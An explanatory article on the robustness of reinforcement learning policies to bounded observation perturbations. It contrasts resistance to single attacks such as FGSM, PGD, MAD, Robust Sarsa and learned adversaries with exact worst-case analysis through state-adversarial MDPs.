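# Robustness of reinforcement learning policies: resisting one attack versus resisting every bounded perturbation

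## Policies, observations and bounded perturbations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. The learned decision rule is called a *policy*. At each step, the policy takes in a description of its surroundings, such as a camera image or a set of sensor readings, and returns an action. If the description is slightly wrong, because a sensor drifts or someone has tampered with the data, a policy that normally performs well may return a bad or even disastrous action. A policy is robust if it keeps performing well despite such errors.

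Researchers use the word "robust" for claims of quite different strength. A team may call a policy robust because it tried a particular way of generating errors and saw no damage, or because it proved that no error below a given size can cause any. The difference is easiest to see with exact definitions of the environment, the policy and the allowed errors.

### The environment and the policy

The usual model of an environment is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, including an initial state $s_0$, and a set of actions. A transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that the environment moves from state $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, and a reward function $rew(s,a)$ gives the numerical reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

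*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) gives a toy example with four states. A patient starts in state 0. Treatment $a_0$ leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to an intermediate state with probability 0.7. Treatment $a_1$ leads to the same intermediate state with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. Only one treatment is available in the intermediate state, and it leads to survival with probability 0.8 and to death with probability 0.2.

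A policy, written $\pi$, maps what the program observes to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. In deep reinforcement learning the map is a neural network. Training searches for a policy with a high *expected discounted reward*,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N}\gamma^t\, rew(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $N$ is the length of the episode and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the total.

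An MDP does not specify which action to take in each state. Fixing a policy removes this choice and turns the MDP into a *Markov chain*, a model with transition probabilities but no actions. This is called the chain induced by the policy. In the sepsis example, a policy that picks $a_0$ in state 0 induces a chain in which the patient survives with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.86$. Under a policy that picks $a_1$ there, the survival probability is $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$.

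The induced chain is often much smaller than the MDP, because a given policy never visits most of the states. In *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), the MDP for a taxi carrying passengers around a grid on limited fuel had 8,576 states, and the chain induced by one trained policy had 252.

### The true state and the observation

A policy acts on an *observation*, which may differ from the state of the environment. In the full-size sepsis benchmark that Gross analyses, for instance, the environment stores a patient's condition as a single integer, while the policy receives 47 clinical features. Most work on robustness, like the definitions below, uses a simpler set-up in which a state is a list of features and, when nobody interferes, the observation is that same list.

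The adversary considered here changes the observation but not the state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, illustrate this with a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. Suppose the GPS places the car two metres to the left of its actual position. The policy returns a turn that would be safe from the reported position, but the car makes it from its actual position and hits the wall.

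In symbols, let $\delta(s)$ be the observation that the adversary substitutes when the true state is $s$. For a policy that returns a single action, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ becomes

$$T_{\pi,\delta}(s,s') = T(s,\ \pi(\delta(s)),\ s').$$

The false observation is an input only to $\pi$, and the transition still starts from the true state $s$. So the adversary in the sepsis example cannot change the 0.6 chance of death that follows $a_1$. It can only give the policy an observation that makes it return $a_1$.

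Some related problems have similar names but differ from this one. In robust MDPs, the transition probabilities themselves can vary, which suits a robot whose mass or limb length is uncertain. In two-player games, the opponent's moves alter the true state. Partially observable MDPs separate state from observation, but the observation follows fixed probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues point out that these cannot represent an error chosen to do the most damage. In the problem studied here, the adversary can represent a person or the worst case of ordinary measurement noise.

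The study of such attacks on trained deep policies goes back to *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017). *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark paper, credits it with the first systematic demonstration.

### Perturbation sets and attacks

An adversary with no limits makes the question trivial, since it can replace every observation with nonsense. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each state $s$ a *perturbation set* $B(s)$, which contains every observation the adversary may show when the true state is $s$. In principle the set can have any shape that suits the task. The common choice is a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the true state:

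$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s}-s\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure distance. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the most common choice, the distance between two lists of features is the largest difference in any single feature. If a car's true coordinates are $(4.0,\ 7.0)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the adversary may report any first coordinate from 3.5 to 4.5 together with any second coordinate from 6.5 to 7.5. It may report $(4.5,\ 6.5)$, where both coordinates are off by 0.5, but not $(4.6,\ 7.0)$, where the second coordinate is correct but the first is off by 0.6.

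The ball's boundary depends on the norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, which puts $(4.5,\ 6.5)$ about 0.71 from the true position, outside the ball. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute differences, which puts the point 1.0 away, also outside the ball. Huang and colleagues explain that the choice of norm depends on the kind of change the researcher has in mind. The $\ell_\infty$ norm fits an adversary who may shift every feature by a tiny amount, and the $\ell_1$ norm fits one who changes only a few features, possibly by a lot.

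If the features are whole numbers, the ball contains finitely many observations. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a taxi's grid position has nine possible readings, including the true one, or fewer at the edge of the map. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) defines the bound with the $\ell_\infty$ norm but lets the adversary alter only one named feature at a time, which leaves three readings for $\varepsilon = 1$. A guarantee over that smaller set does not cover errors in two features at once.

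A single $\varepsilon$ for all features is convenient but rather crude. Features have different units and matter to different degrees, so "robust at $\varepsilon = 0.4$" covers errors that have little in common. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, took a trained policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and added a constant offset to one feature at a time. Without an offset, the policy earned an average total reward of 3,547.9. An offset of 0.4 on the torso's angle made no noticeable difference (3,583.8 over 20 episodes), but the same offset on the torso's angular velocity cut the reward to 414.6.

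Adversaries also differ in whether $\varepsilon$ limits the perturbation at each step or over a whole episode. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the usual convention and applies the limit at each step separately. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead bounds the size of the whole sequence of perturbations over an episode, which makes the adversary much weaker for the same $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, a total of 0.5 spread evenly over 100 steps allows a perturbation of only 0.05 at each. From here on, $\varepsilon$ is a limit per step unless the text says otherwise.

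An *attack* is a function $\delta$ that assigns to each state $s$ one observation from the set $B(s)$. An *attack method* is a procedure for producing such a function. A typical method takes the policy network and the current state, estimates which direction of change is most damaging, and returns one perturbed observation. Applying the method at every state produces one attack.

Many other attacks exist that it does not produce. Even if the taxi's adversary could act only in the 252 states of the induced chain, with three allowed observations in each, it could choose among $3^{252}$ attacks, a number with 121 digits.

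### Events over time

Expected discounted reward can measure the harm an attack does, but it combines every kind of failure into one number. A taxi that never picks up its passenger and a taxi that picks the passenger up but never reaches the destination both lose reward. To tell such failures apart, Gross and colleagues specify the event of interest directly in *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), a formal language for the probability of events over time.

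PCTL formulas describe runs of the model, that is, sequences of states. Three constructions cover most of what follows, and PRISM's *The P operator*, a page in the manual of a widely used verification program, gives their meanings:

- "Eventually", written $F\,a$, holds for a run if $a$ is true at some point along it.
- "Until", written $a\ U\ b$, holds if $b$ becomes true at some point and $a$ is true in every state before that. A run in which $b$ never happens does not count.
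- "Within $t$ steps", written $F_{\le t}\,a$, holds if $a$ becomes true in at most $t$ transitions.

One property that Gross and colleagues examine for the taxi is $F(empty \wedge pass)$, which says that at some point the tank is empty and ($\wedge$) a passenger is on board. Both conditions must hold in the same state, so a taxi that delivers its passenger and then runs out of fuel with nobody on board does not satisfy the formula. The "until" formula $fuel \ge 4\ U\ pass$ describes a taxi whose fuel never falls below 4 before it has a passenger.

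The expression $P(\varphi)$ is the probability that a run from the initial state satisfies $\varphi$ when the policy makes the decisions. For the trained taxi policy, $P(F(empty \wedge pass))$ is 0 without an attack. For a second policy, which steers around moving obstacles, $P(F_{\le 100}\,collision)$ is 0.1, so about one run in ten has a collision within the first 100 steps. In the sepsis example, the policy that picks $a_0$ has $P(F\,death) = 0.14$ but $P(F_{\le 1}\,death) = 0$, because nobody dies before the second step under that treatment. Under $a_1$, the two values are 0.68 and 0.6.

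A query can also include a threshold, which makes the answer yes or no. In PRISM's notation, `P<0.1 [ F empty ]` tests whether the probability is below 0.1, while `P=? [ F empty ]` returns the probability. Programs that evaluate such queries are called *model checkers*. Storm, which produced the taxi results, computes its answers from the full table of transition probabilities rather than from a sample of simulated runs.

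The probability of achieving a goal depends on both the policy and the environment. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, show this with a children's board game in which the players must collect fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. With the same rules and dice, the players gather all the cherries in time with probability 0.77 if they play to maximise their chance of winning, and 0.91 if they play for the cherries alone. An attack similarly changes the policy's behaviour by feeding it false observations, so that it acts like a different policy.

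### Two claims about harm

Write $P_\delta(\varphi)$ for the probability of $\varphi$ when attack $\delta$ is in force, and $P(\varphi)$, as before, for the probability without an attack. Let $\delta_m$ be the attack that some method $m$ produces. The weaker claim is that *this method's perturbations do no harm*:

$$P_{\delta_m}(\varphi) = P(\varphi).$$

This is a statement about one function. The stronger claim is that *no perturbation in the set does harm*:

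$$\text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \delta(s)\in B(s) \text{ at every state } s:\quad P_\delta(\varphi) = P(\varphi).$$

The stronger claim implies the weaker one for any method that stays within $B(s)$, but the converse does not hold. Suppose the observation in state 0 of the sepsis example is a single laboratory value, truly 5, that $\varepsilon = 1$ allows readings of 4, 5 and 6, and that the policy returns $a_0$ for 5 and 6 and $a_1$ for 4. A method that returns 6 leaves the probability of death at 0.14, so the weaker claim holds for that method. The reading 4 is also allowed and raises the probability to 0.68, so the stronger claim is false.

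"Harm" here means a change in $P(\varphi)$, which is a stricter test than a change of action. Gross and colleagues call an attack successful at a state if it makes the policy return a different action there. Such an attack may do no harm, since a taxi that drives north and then east instead of east and then north may arrive with the same fuel and passenger. But if no allowed observation changes the action in any state the policy can reach, no attack can change $P(\varphi)$.

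Both claims can be loosened by replacing the exact equality with a tolerance, the $\alpha$ in $(\varepsilon,\alpha)$-robustness, and both can be restated with expected reward in place of $P(\varphi)$. Neither change affects whether a claim covers one attack or every bounded perturbation. Gross and colleagues call zero impact from one method's attack "a weak statement about robustness", because other methods may find different perturbations within the same bound.

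## Why resistance to one attack shows little

An attack method searches the perturbation set, but at each state it evaluates only a few observations out of a set that is usually infinite. Let $J$ be the policy's expected total reward without an attack, and $J_\delta$ the same quantity under attack $\delta$. For any method $m$ that stays within $B(s)$,

$$\underbrace{J-J_{\delta_m}}_{\text{damage found}}\ \le\ \underbrace{J-\min_{\delta} J_\delta}_{\text{worst damage possible}}.$$

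A large value on the left shows that the policy is not robust, because the perturbations that produced it are a counterexample that anyone can replay. A small value gives a lower bound on the worst damage but no upper bound. Either the set contains no harmful perturbations or the search missed them, and we can't tell which from the value alone. The same inequality holds when damage is measured as a change in $P(\varphi)$.

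### Following the gradient

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Huang and colleagues used in their 2017 attacks, takes a single step. It needs a loss $L(\pi,s)$, a number that rises as the policy's output moves away from the action it normally returns. The gradient $\nabla_s L$ lists how fast the loss changes as each feature increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every feature by the full $\varepsilon$:

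$$\hat{s} = s + \varepsilon\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(\pi,s)\big).$$

Suppose a car is at $(4.0,\ 7.0)$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the gradient is $(0.2,\ -3.0)$. FGSM returns $(4.5,\ 6.5)$, one corner of the allowed square. If the loss were linear in the observation, this corner would give the highest loss in the square. But neural networks are not linear, so the gradient at the true position can be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the square. For Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state features, FGSM tries only one of the allowed box's $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ corners.

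*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) splits the move into $K$ smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each:

$$s^{k+1} = s^k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{s^k} L(\pi,s^k)\big),\qquad s^0=s.$$

With $K=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, each step shifts a coordinate by 0.05, so the result cannot leave the ball. Versions with longer steps can leave it, so they move any result that does back to the nearest allowed observation, which is the "projection" in the name.

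In 2020, Zhang and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD against a policy for the Atari game Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. The attack could change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon = 1/255$ of the brightness range, yet it lowered the policy's average score from 21 to −21. They also ran 50 steps against the most robust of their Atari policies, and the rewards fell no further than with ten. This is mild evidence that more steps of PGD would not have lowered the rewards further, but a different attack might have.

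### Estimating what an action costs

A changed action may cost the policy nothing, so some methods search for changes that are expensive. They use a *critic*, a second neural network $Q(s,a)$ that predicts the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. A critic-based attack moves the observation in whichever direction lowers the prediction:

$$s^{k+1} = \mathrm{proj}_{B(s^0)}\Big[s^k - \eta\,\nabla_{s^k} Q\big(s^0,\ \pi(s^k)\big)\Big].$$

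Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathrm{proj}$ keeps the result in the perturbation set. The critic's first input stays at the true state $s^0$ because the action takes effect there. Only the policy receives the false observation $s^k$. Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier version of the attack gave $s^k$ to both the critic and the policy, and they found the corrected form more successful.

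Many training algorithms do not produce such a critic. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used, trains a network $V(s)$ that predicts future reward from the state alone. An attacker with only $V$ can search for an observation with a low predicted value, but that observation may not make the policy take a harmful action. For example, an observation that places a car right beside a wall has a low value, but the policy responds by steering away from the wall, which may be harmless from the car's true position.

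The *maximal action difference* (MAD) attack does without a critic. It searches for the observation that changes the policy's action distribution most:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid \hat{s})\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. It is therefore at its minimum at the starting point $\hat{s}=s$, where its gradient is zero, so an ordinary gradient method would never leave that point. MAD adds random noise to each step to escape it.

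*Robust Sarsa*, which Zhang and colleagues introduced together with MAD, trains a new critic for the attack. The attacker runs the fixed policy, records states, actions and rewards, and minimises

$$\sum_i \big[r_i+\gamma Q(s'_i,a'_i)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_i \max_{\hat{a}\ \text{near}\ a_i}\big(Q(s_i,\hat{a})-Q(s_i,a_i)\big)^2 .$$

The first sum makes each prediction agree with the reward received plus the prediction for the next step. The second sum penalises a critic whose prediction jumps when the action changes slightly, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The attacker then uses the trained critic in the critic-based formula above.

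### The same policy under different attacks

Zhang and colleagues tried these methods on a Walker2d policy that they had trained with ordinary PPO. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 on normalised features and averaged the reward over 50 episodes.

| Attack | Average reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,619.5 | – |
| Critic (using $V$) | 4,589.3 | 0.7% |
| Random noise | 4,480.0 | 3.0% |
| Maximal action difference | 4,469.1 | 3.3% |
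| Robust Sarsa | 913.7 | 80.2% |

The critic attack did less damage than random noise. A tester who had stopped after the first three attacks would have reported that the policy loses at most 3.3% of its reward. All four attacks chose from the same perturbation set, so the observations that caused the 80% loss in the fourth were available to all of them.

A weak attack can also make the less robust of two policies look better. Zhang and colleagues trained a second Walker2d policy with a penalty for changing its actions under perturbation. Under MAD, the ordinary policy earned slightly more than the penalized one (4,469.1 against 4,343.4), but under Robust Sarsa it earned less than half as much (913.7 against 2,168.2).

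An attack that fails on one task may succeed on another. On Humanoid, a simulated human-like robot, MAD cut the reward of an ordinary PPO policy from 5,270.6 to 1,140.3 at $\varepsilon=0.075$. The same policy earned 5,648.3 under random noise, more than it earned undisturbed, though rewards varied widely between episodes.

### An adversary trained by reinforcement learning

All the methods so far compute each perturbation separately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, instead train a second network to attack over whole episodes. This adversary network takes the true state $s$ and outputs a change $\Delta$, and the program clips $s+\Delta$ to the perturbation set. The policy acts on the clipped state, the environment moves to its next state and returns a reward $r$, and the adversary receives $-r$. After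 each batch of steps, PPO updates the adversary to increase its own reward and so reduce the policy's.

This method needs no access to the policy's gradients, only the ability to run it. Solving the adversary's learning problem exactly would give the worst-case adversary, but a neural network trained on samples only approximates that solution. The paper therefore puts "optimal" in quotation marks when describing the trained attack.

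The learned adversary seriously degraded the performance of several policies that had withstood earlier attacks fairly well. The table compares it with the strongest of five earlier attacks: critic, random noise, MAD, Robust Sarsa and Snooping, which runs MAD on an imitation of the policy and transfers the result to the original. Ant is a simulated four-legged runner, and HalfCheetah is a two-legged one. An LSTM is a type of network that remembers past observations.

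| Task and policy | No attack | Strongest earlier attack | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, PPO with LSTM | 5,609 | 2,899 | −886 |
| Ant, PPO with LSTM | 5,696 | 1,069 | −513 |
| Ant, penalty on action changes | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| Walker2d, penalty on action changes | 4,487 | 3,668 | 2,908 |
| Hopper, trained against critic attack | 2,755 | 1,219 | 291 |

Four of the five earlier attacks left the HalfCheetah policy with more than 4,000 points. The Hopper policy was exposed to the critic attack throughout training. It kept 2,681 of its 2,755 points under that attack, but only 291 under the learned adversary.

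Even so, Robust Sarsa did more damage than the learned adversary to 5 of the 28 policies tested, although Zhang and colleagues had trained 100 to 200 adversaries for each policy, with different settings, and kept the most harmful. They write that under such an evaluation "the strongest adversary determines the true robustness of an agent". This is an overstatement, because the strongest adversary they trained gives only an upper limit on the worst-case reward.

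A later attack showed how loose the limit could be. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first train a "deceptive policy" $\pi^-$, which controls the robot directly and aims for the lowest possible reward. At each state they then use PGD to search for an allowed observation that makes the original policy imitate it:

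$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s})\,\|\,\pi^-(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

They ran this attack on the policies that Zhang and colleagues had released. The ordinary Hopper policy had scored 636 against the strongest of the hundreds of adversaries at $\varepsilon=0.075$, but it scored 112 against the two-stage attack at the slightly smaller $\varepsilon=0.07$. The two-stage attack reduced the score more than the learned adversary did on three of four tasks. The exception was HalfCheetah, where the policy scored −658 against the learned adversary and −315 against the two-stage attack.

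### How a search misses harmful perturbations

An attack can fail because the gradient vanishes or points the wrong way, a problem known as *gradient masking*. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls a defence gradient-masked when the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest harmful input.

Rounding alone can produce this effect. Suppose a policy gives one action a score of 120 and the only alternative a score of 0. The usual conversion of scores into probabilities gives the alternative a probability of about $10^{-52}$, which a computer rounds to zero in single precision. The gradient of the loss is then zero, so FGSM returns the true observation unchanged. The tester records no damage, even if a slightly different observation would reverse the scores.

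*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients of this kind in networks that classify marks on voting ballots, and overcame them with a modified loss function. Gradients can also be nonzero but change erratically. In the defence examined in the 2024 paper, the loss surface around an input was jagged, with many local minima, partly because the defence applied random processing to each image. A plot of that surface would have shown the original evaluators that their gradient attacks proved little.

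In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct label. One small network's accuracy under PGD was 56%, compared with 5% after ordinary training. Reinforcement learning had made the gradients smaller and their directions unstable, so PGD made little progress. But perturbed images made to fool an ordinarily trained network also fooled the new one, so harmful inputs still existed within the allowed distance and PGD had failed to find them. The percentages do not carry over to policies that act over many steps, because these classifiers make a single decision, but PGD attacks on such policies depend on the same kind of gradient.

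A poor critic misdirects a search in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2020 by removing the second sum from the Robust Sarsa loss, which let the critic's predictions jump. An ordinary PPO policy for Hopper earned 2,757.0 under this altered attack, against 779.4 under the full version. On Humanoid, however, the attack was stronger without the second sum (716.4 against 1,036.0). An attacker cannot know in advance which critic will work, so the 2021 evaluation tried 30 settings of Robust Sarsa on every policy.

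Some attacks would miss the worst case even with perfect gradients, because they optimize the wrong objective. FGSM, PGD with the loss above and MAD all push the policy away from its usual action at every state, regardless of what happens next. Qiaoben and colleagues use a small grid world to show that this can rule out the worst outcome. One end cell gives a reward of +1 and another gives −1. The best and worst routes share a cell, and both go right from there. The most damaging adversary leaves the observation in that cell unchanged and perturbs later ones. An attack that pushes the policy away from "right" in the shared cell also steers it away from the −1.

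A critic's estimate $Q$ accounts for steps further ahead, but it is usually the return expected if the policy receives true observations from the next step on. Suppose an action takes a robot close to a ledge. The critic rates the action as nearly harmless because the robot would walk away and lose little if its later observations were accurate, but another false observation at the next step would make it fall. Qiaoben and colleagues find that both the ordinary critic attack and Robust Sarsa assume accurate later observations.

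*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) similarly criticizes methods that borrow gradient attacks from image classification for treating each step as independent. (The "mask" in its title selects which features to perturb and is unrelated to gradient masking.) *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that perturbations in a sequential task compound along the trajectory. A small error can therefore lead to a state where another small error causes failure.

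### The case for testing with attacks

Researchers still have good reasons to run attacks. FGSM needs one gradient computation per step. Once Qiaoben and colleagues had trained a deceptive policy, their two-stage attack with a single gradient step took less than a minute in each of the Atari games they tried. A learned adversary needs much more computation, but it only has to run the policy, so it also works on large or unusual networks that are hard to analyse mathematically.

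Engineers can also learn from a successful attack. They can replay the episode in which the robot ran backwards, find the step where it turned and change the training. Every attack result also sets an upper limit on the average reward that a proof could guarantee. Robust Sarsa reduced the Walker2d policy's average reward to 913.7 at $\varepsilon=0.05$, so nobody could correctly guarantee that policy an average of 1,000 at the same $\varepsilon$.

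Testing a policy against several strong attacks gives much better evidence of robustness than testing it against one, provided the attacks fail for different reasons. A learned adversary does not use the policy's gradients, so it may succeed where masked gradients stop PGD. Its training may get stuck in cases where Robust Sarsa's does not, as happened with 5 of the 28 policies. It is therefore sensible to report the lowest reward under any attack in the set, as Zhang and colleagues did in both papers.

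Researchers should also test a defence with *adaptive* attacks, which are designed to get around that particular defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* describes a familiar pattern in which researchers test a defence with FGSM and PGD, and others later break it with adaptive attacks. Similarly, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that earlier robust training methods for reinforcement learning did not hold up against stronger attacks.

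Testing a policy against a set of attacks cannot show how much more damage an untried attack could do. In Qiaoben and colleagues' results for one Ant policy at $\varepsilon=0.15$, the reward without an attack was 5,861. The critic attack reduced this to 5,071, MAD to 1,648, Robust Sarsa to 413, the learned adversary to −493 and the two-stage attack to −841. The first four attack results gave no indication of how low the next would be, and −841 may not be the worst possible. Adding attacks can lower the lowest reward found but never raise it. If several more attacks fail to lower it, that is encouraging, but it may only mean that they share a weakness.

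Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026 is uneven. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks on states, actions, rewards and the model itself, so papers that all claim robustness "to adversarial attacks" may have tested different things. *RoAd-RL* found that even papers that perturb observations use different attack settings, perturbation limits and performance measures, which makes their claims hard to compare. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for policies that plan with a learned model of the world, warns that apparent robustness can depend strongly on the evaluation protocol. Stronger tests exist, such as SA-RL and PA-AD, two families of adversaries trained by reinforcement learning that *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes as adaptive attacks.

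Standard software makes results easier to reproduce, but it does not make the attacks stronger. *RoAd-RL* evaluated 192 combinations of attacks and defences on a lunar lander and a highway-driving task. Its library provides three adversarial attacks: FGSM, PGD and a method that alters only the most influential features. All three follow the gradient of the policy's loss at the current step. Of the attacks on the 2020 Walker2d policy, MAD is the most similar to these three, and it reduced that policy's reward by 3.3%, while Robust Sarsa reduced it by 80%.

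## Defining robustness over every allowed perturbation

The worst damage any allowed attack can do to a fixed policy is a definite number. In a small environment with known transition probabilities, a short program can compute it exactly without trying attacks one by one. Zhang and colleagues gave the definition behind this calculation in 2020.

### The state-adversarial decision process

A *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, or SA-MDP, has six components:

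$$(S,\ A,\ B,\ rew,\ T,\ \gamma).$$

Five of the elements make up an ordinary MDP. The added element, $B$, assigns a perturbation set $B(s)$ to every state $s$. The adversary has access to the true state $s$ when it picks an observation $\hat s$ from $B(s)$.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary is *stationary* (it follows the same rule at all times), *deterministic* (it always shows the same observation in the same state) and *Markovian* (it looks only at the current state). FGSM fits this description because it computes each perturbation from the current state and a fixed network. An adversary that remembers the past or acts at random can do no more damage to a fixed policy without memory, which can be shown by writing the attack as a decision process of its own.

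Let $V_{\pi,\delta}(s)$ be the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$ and attack $\delta$, in an episode with no fixed end. The worst-case value of the policy is

$$\underline V_\pi(s)=\min_{\delta} V_{\pi,\delta}(s),$$

where the minimum runs over every attack that stays within the perturbation sets.

### Computing the worst case

The calculation keeps a table $V$ with one estimate per state and improves it with the *worst-case Bellman operator* $\mathcal L$:

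$$(\mathcal L V)(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_{a}\pi(a\mid \hat s)\Big[rew(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

For each state, the program looks up how the policy responds to each allowed observation. For each response, it adds the immediate reward to the discounted estimate for the next state, and it keeps the lowest total. The program repeats this sweep over all the states until the table stops changing.

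The table converges to the same values from any starting estimates. Suppose two tables differ by at most $d$ in any state. For a given observation, the immediate rewards are the same for both tables, and the rest of each total is $\gamma$ times an average of table entries, so the totals differ by at most $\gamma d$. Taking the minimum over the same set of observations cannot increase this difference. Each sweep therefore multiplies the largest difference from the final table by at most $\gamma$.

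The final table also gives the exact worst case. The adversary's choice of observation in one state does not restrict its choice in another, so the most damaging observations from all the states combine into a single attack that achieves the minimum in every state. The program therefore does not have to check the enormous number of possible attacks one by one. With three allowed observations in each of the taxi's 8,576 states, a sweep evaluates only 25,728 pairs of state and observation.

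Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with three states in a ring. In each state, the policy can stay or move to the next state. It earns a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may report any state at any time.

| Policy | Value from states 1, 2, 3 without an adversary | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
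| Leave 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Toss a coin everywhere | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |

The policy that is best without an adversary loses everything when there is one. The adversary reports state 2 when the true state is 1, so the policy stays, and reports state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3, so the policy moves on. The other three policies lose nothing because they ignore their observations. For the coin-tossing policy, the estimates start at zero and rise to 0.5, 0.995, 1.485 and so on towards 50. Each sweep removes 1% of the remaining gap, so it takes 848 sweeps to come within 0.01.

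The method is limited because the program needs the transition probabilities and must find the true minimum over $B(s)$. It can check every element if $B(s)$ is finite, but not if $B(s)$ is a box of real-valued observations that feed into a neural network. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes finding the optimal adversary in such cases as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

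### The adversary's own decision process

The minimum over attacks looks unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, but Zhang and colleagues show that it is one. Fix the policy $\pi$ and treat it as part of the environment. The states stay as they are. The adversary's possible "actions" in state $s$ are the observations in $B(s)$. Its transition probabilities and rewards follow by averaging over the policy's response:

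$$\hat T(s,\hat s,s')=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,T(s,a,s'),\qquad \widehat{rew}(s,\hat s)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,rew(s,a).$$

The minus sign makes the adversary's reward the negative of the policy's. The result is an ordinary MDP whose optimal policy is the worst-case adversary for $\pi$.

The sepsis example illustrates the merger. As before, the policy gives treatment $a_1$ only if the laboratory value, which is truly 5, reads 4. In state 0, the adversary can show 4, 5 or 6. Showing 4 has the transition probabilities of $a_1$, and showing 5 or 6 has those of $a_0$. If the policy receives a reward of 1 for survival and there is no discounting, the adversary's expected reward is −0.32 for showing 4 and −0.86 for showing 5 or 6, so it shows 4. If the policy instead chose each treatment with probability 0.5 at a reading of 4, the transition probabilities for showing 4 would be 0.15 for survival,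 0.55 for the intermediate state and 0.30 for death.

An ordinary discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is stationary, deterministic and Markovian. Some worst-case adversary therefore has this form, and memory or randomness would not make it stronger. For this argument to cover an event such as a collision within 100 steps, the state must include the step count, because the adversary's best choice of observation may depend on how many steps remain. Likewise, if the policy under attack has memory, as an LSTM does, the state must include the contents of that memory.

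In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues applied this construction to a grid with a target worth +1, which ends the game, and several traps worth −1 each. They computed the agent's policy with policy iteration, an exact method that stores the best action for every cell in a table. Without an adversary, the agent walks straight to the target. The adversary can report any of the four neighbouring cells instead of the true one, and its optimal reports make the agent step into traps repeatedly. The paper gives the agent's reward as $-\infty$, which is correct only if rewards are not discounted. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9 and at most one trap per step, the discounted reward cannot fall below −10.

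This failure occurs even though the policy is an error-free table rather than a neural network. The table holds the best action for each cell, but that action can be terrible in an adjacent cell. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish the weakness of a network that processes its input incorrectly from the *intrinsic* weakness of a policy that relies too heavily on its input. Training a more accurate network can fix only the first.

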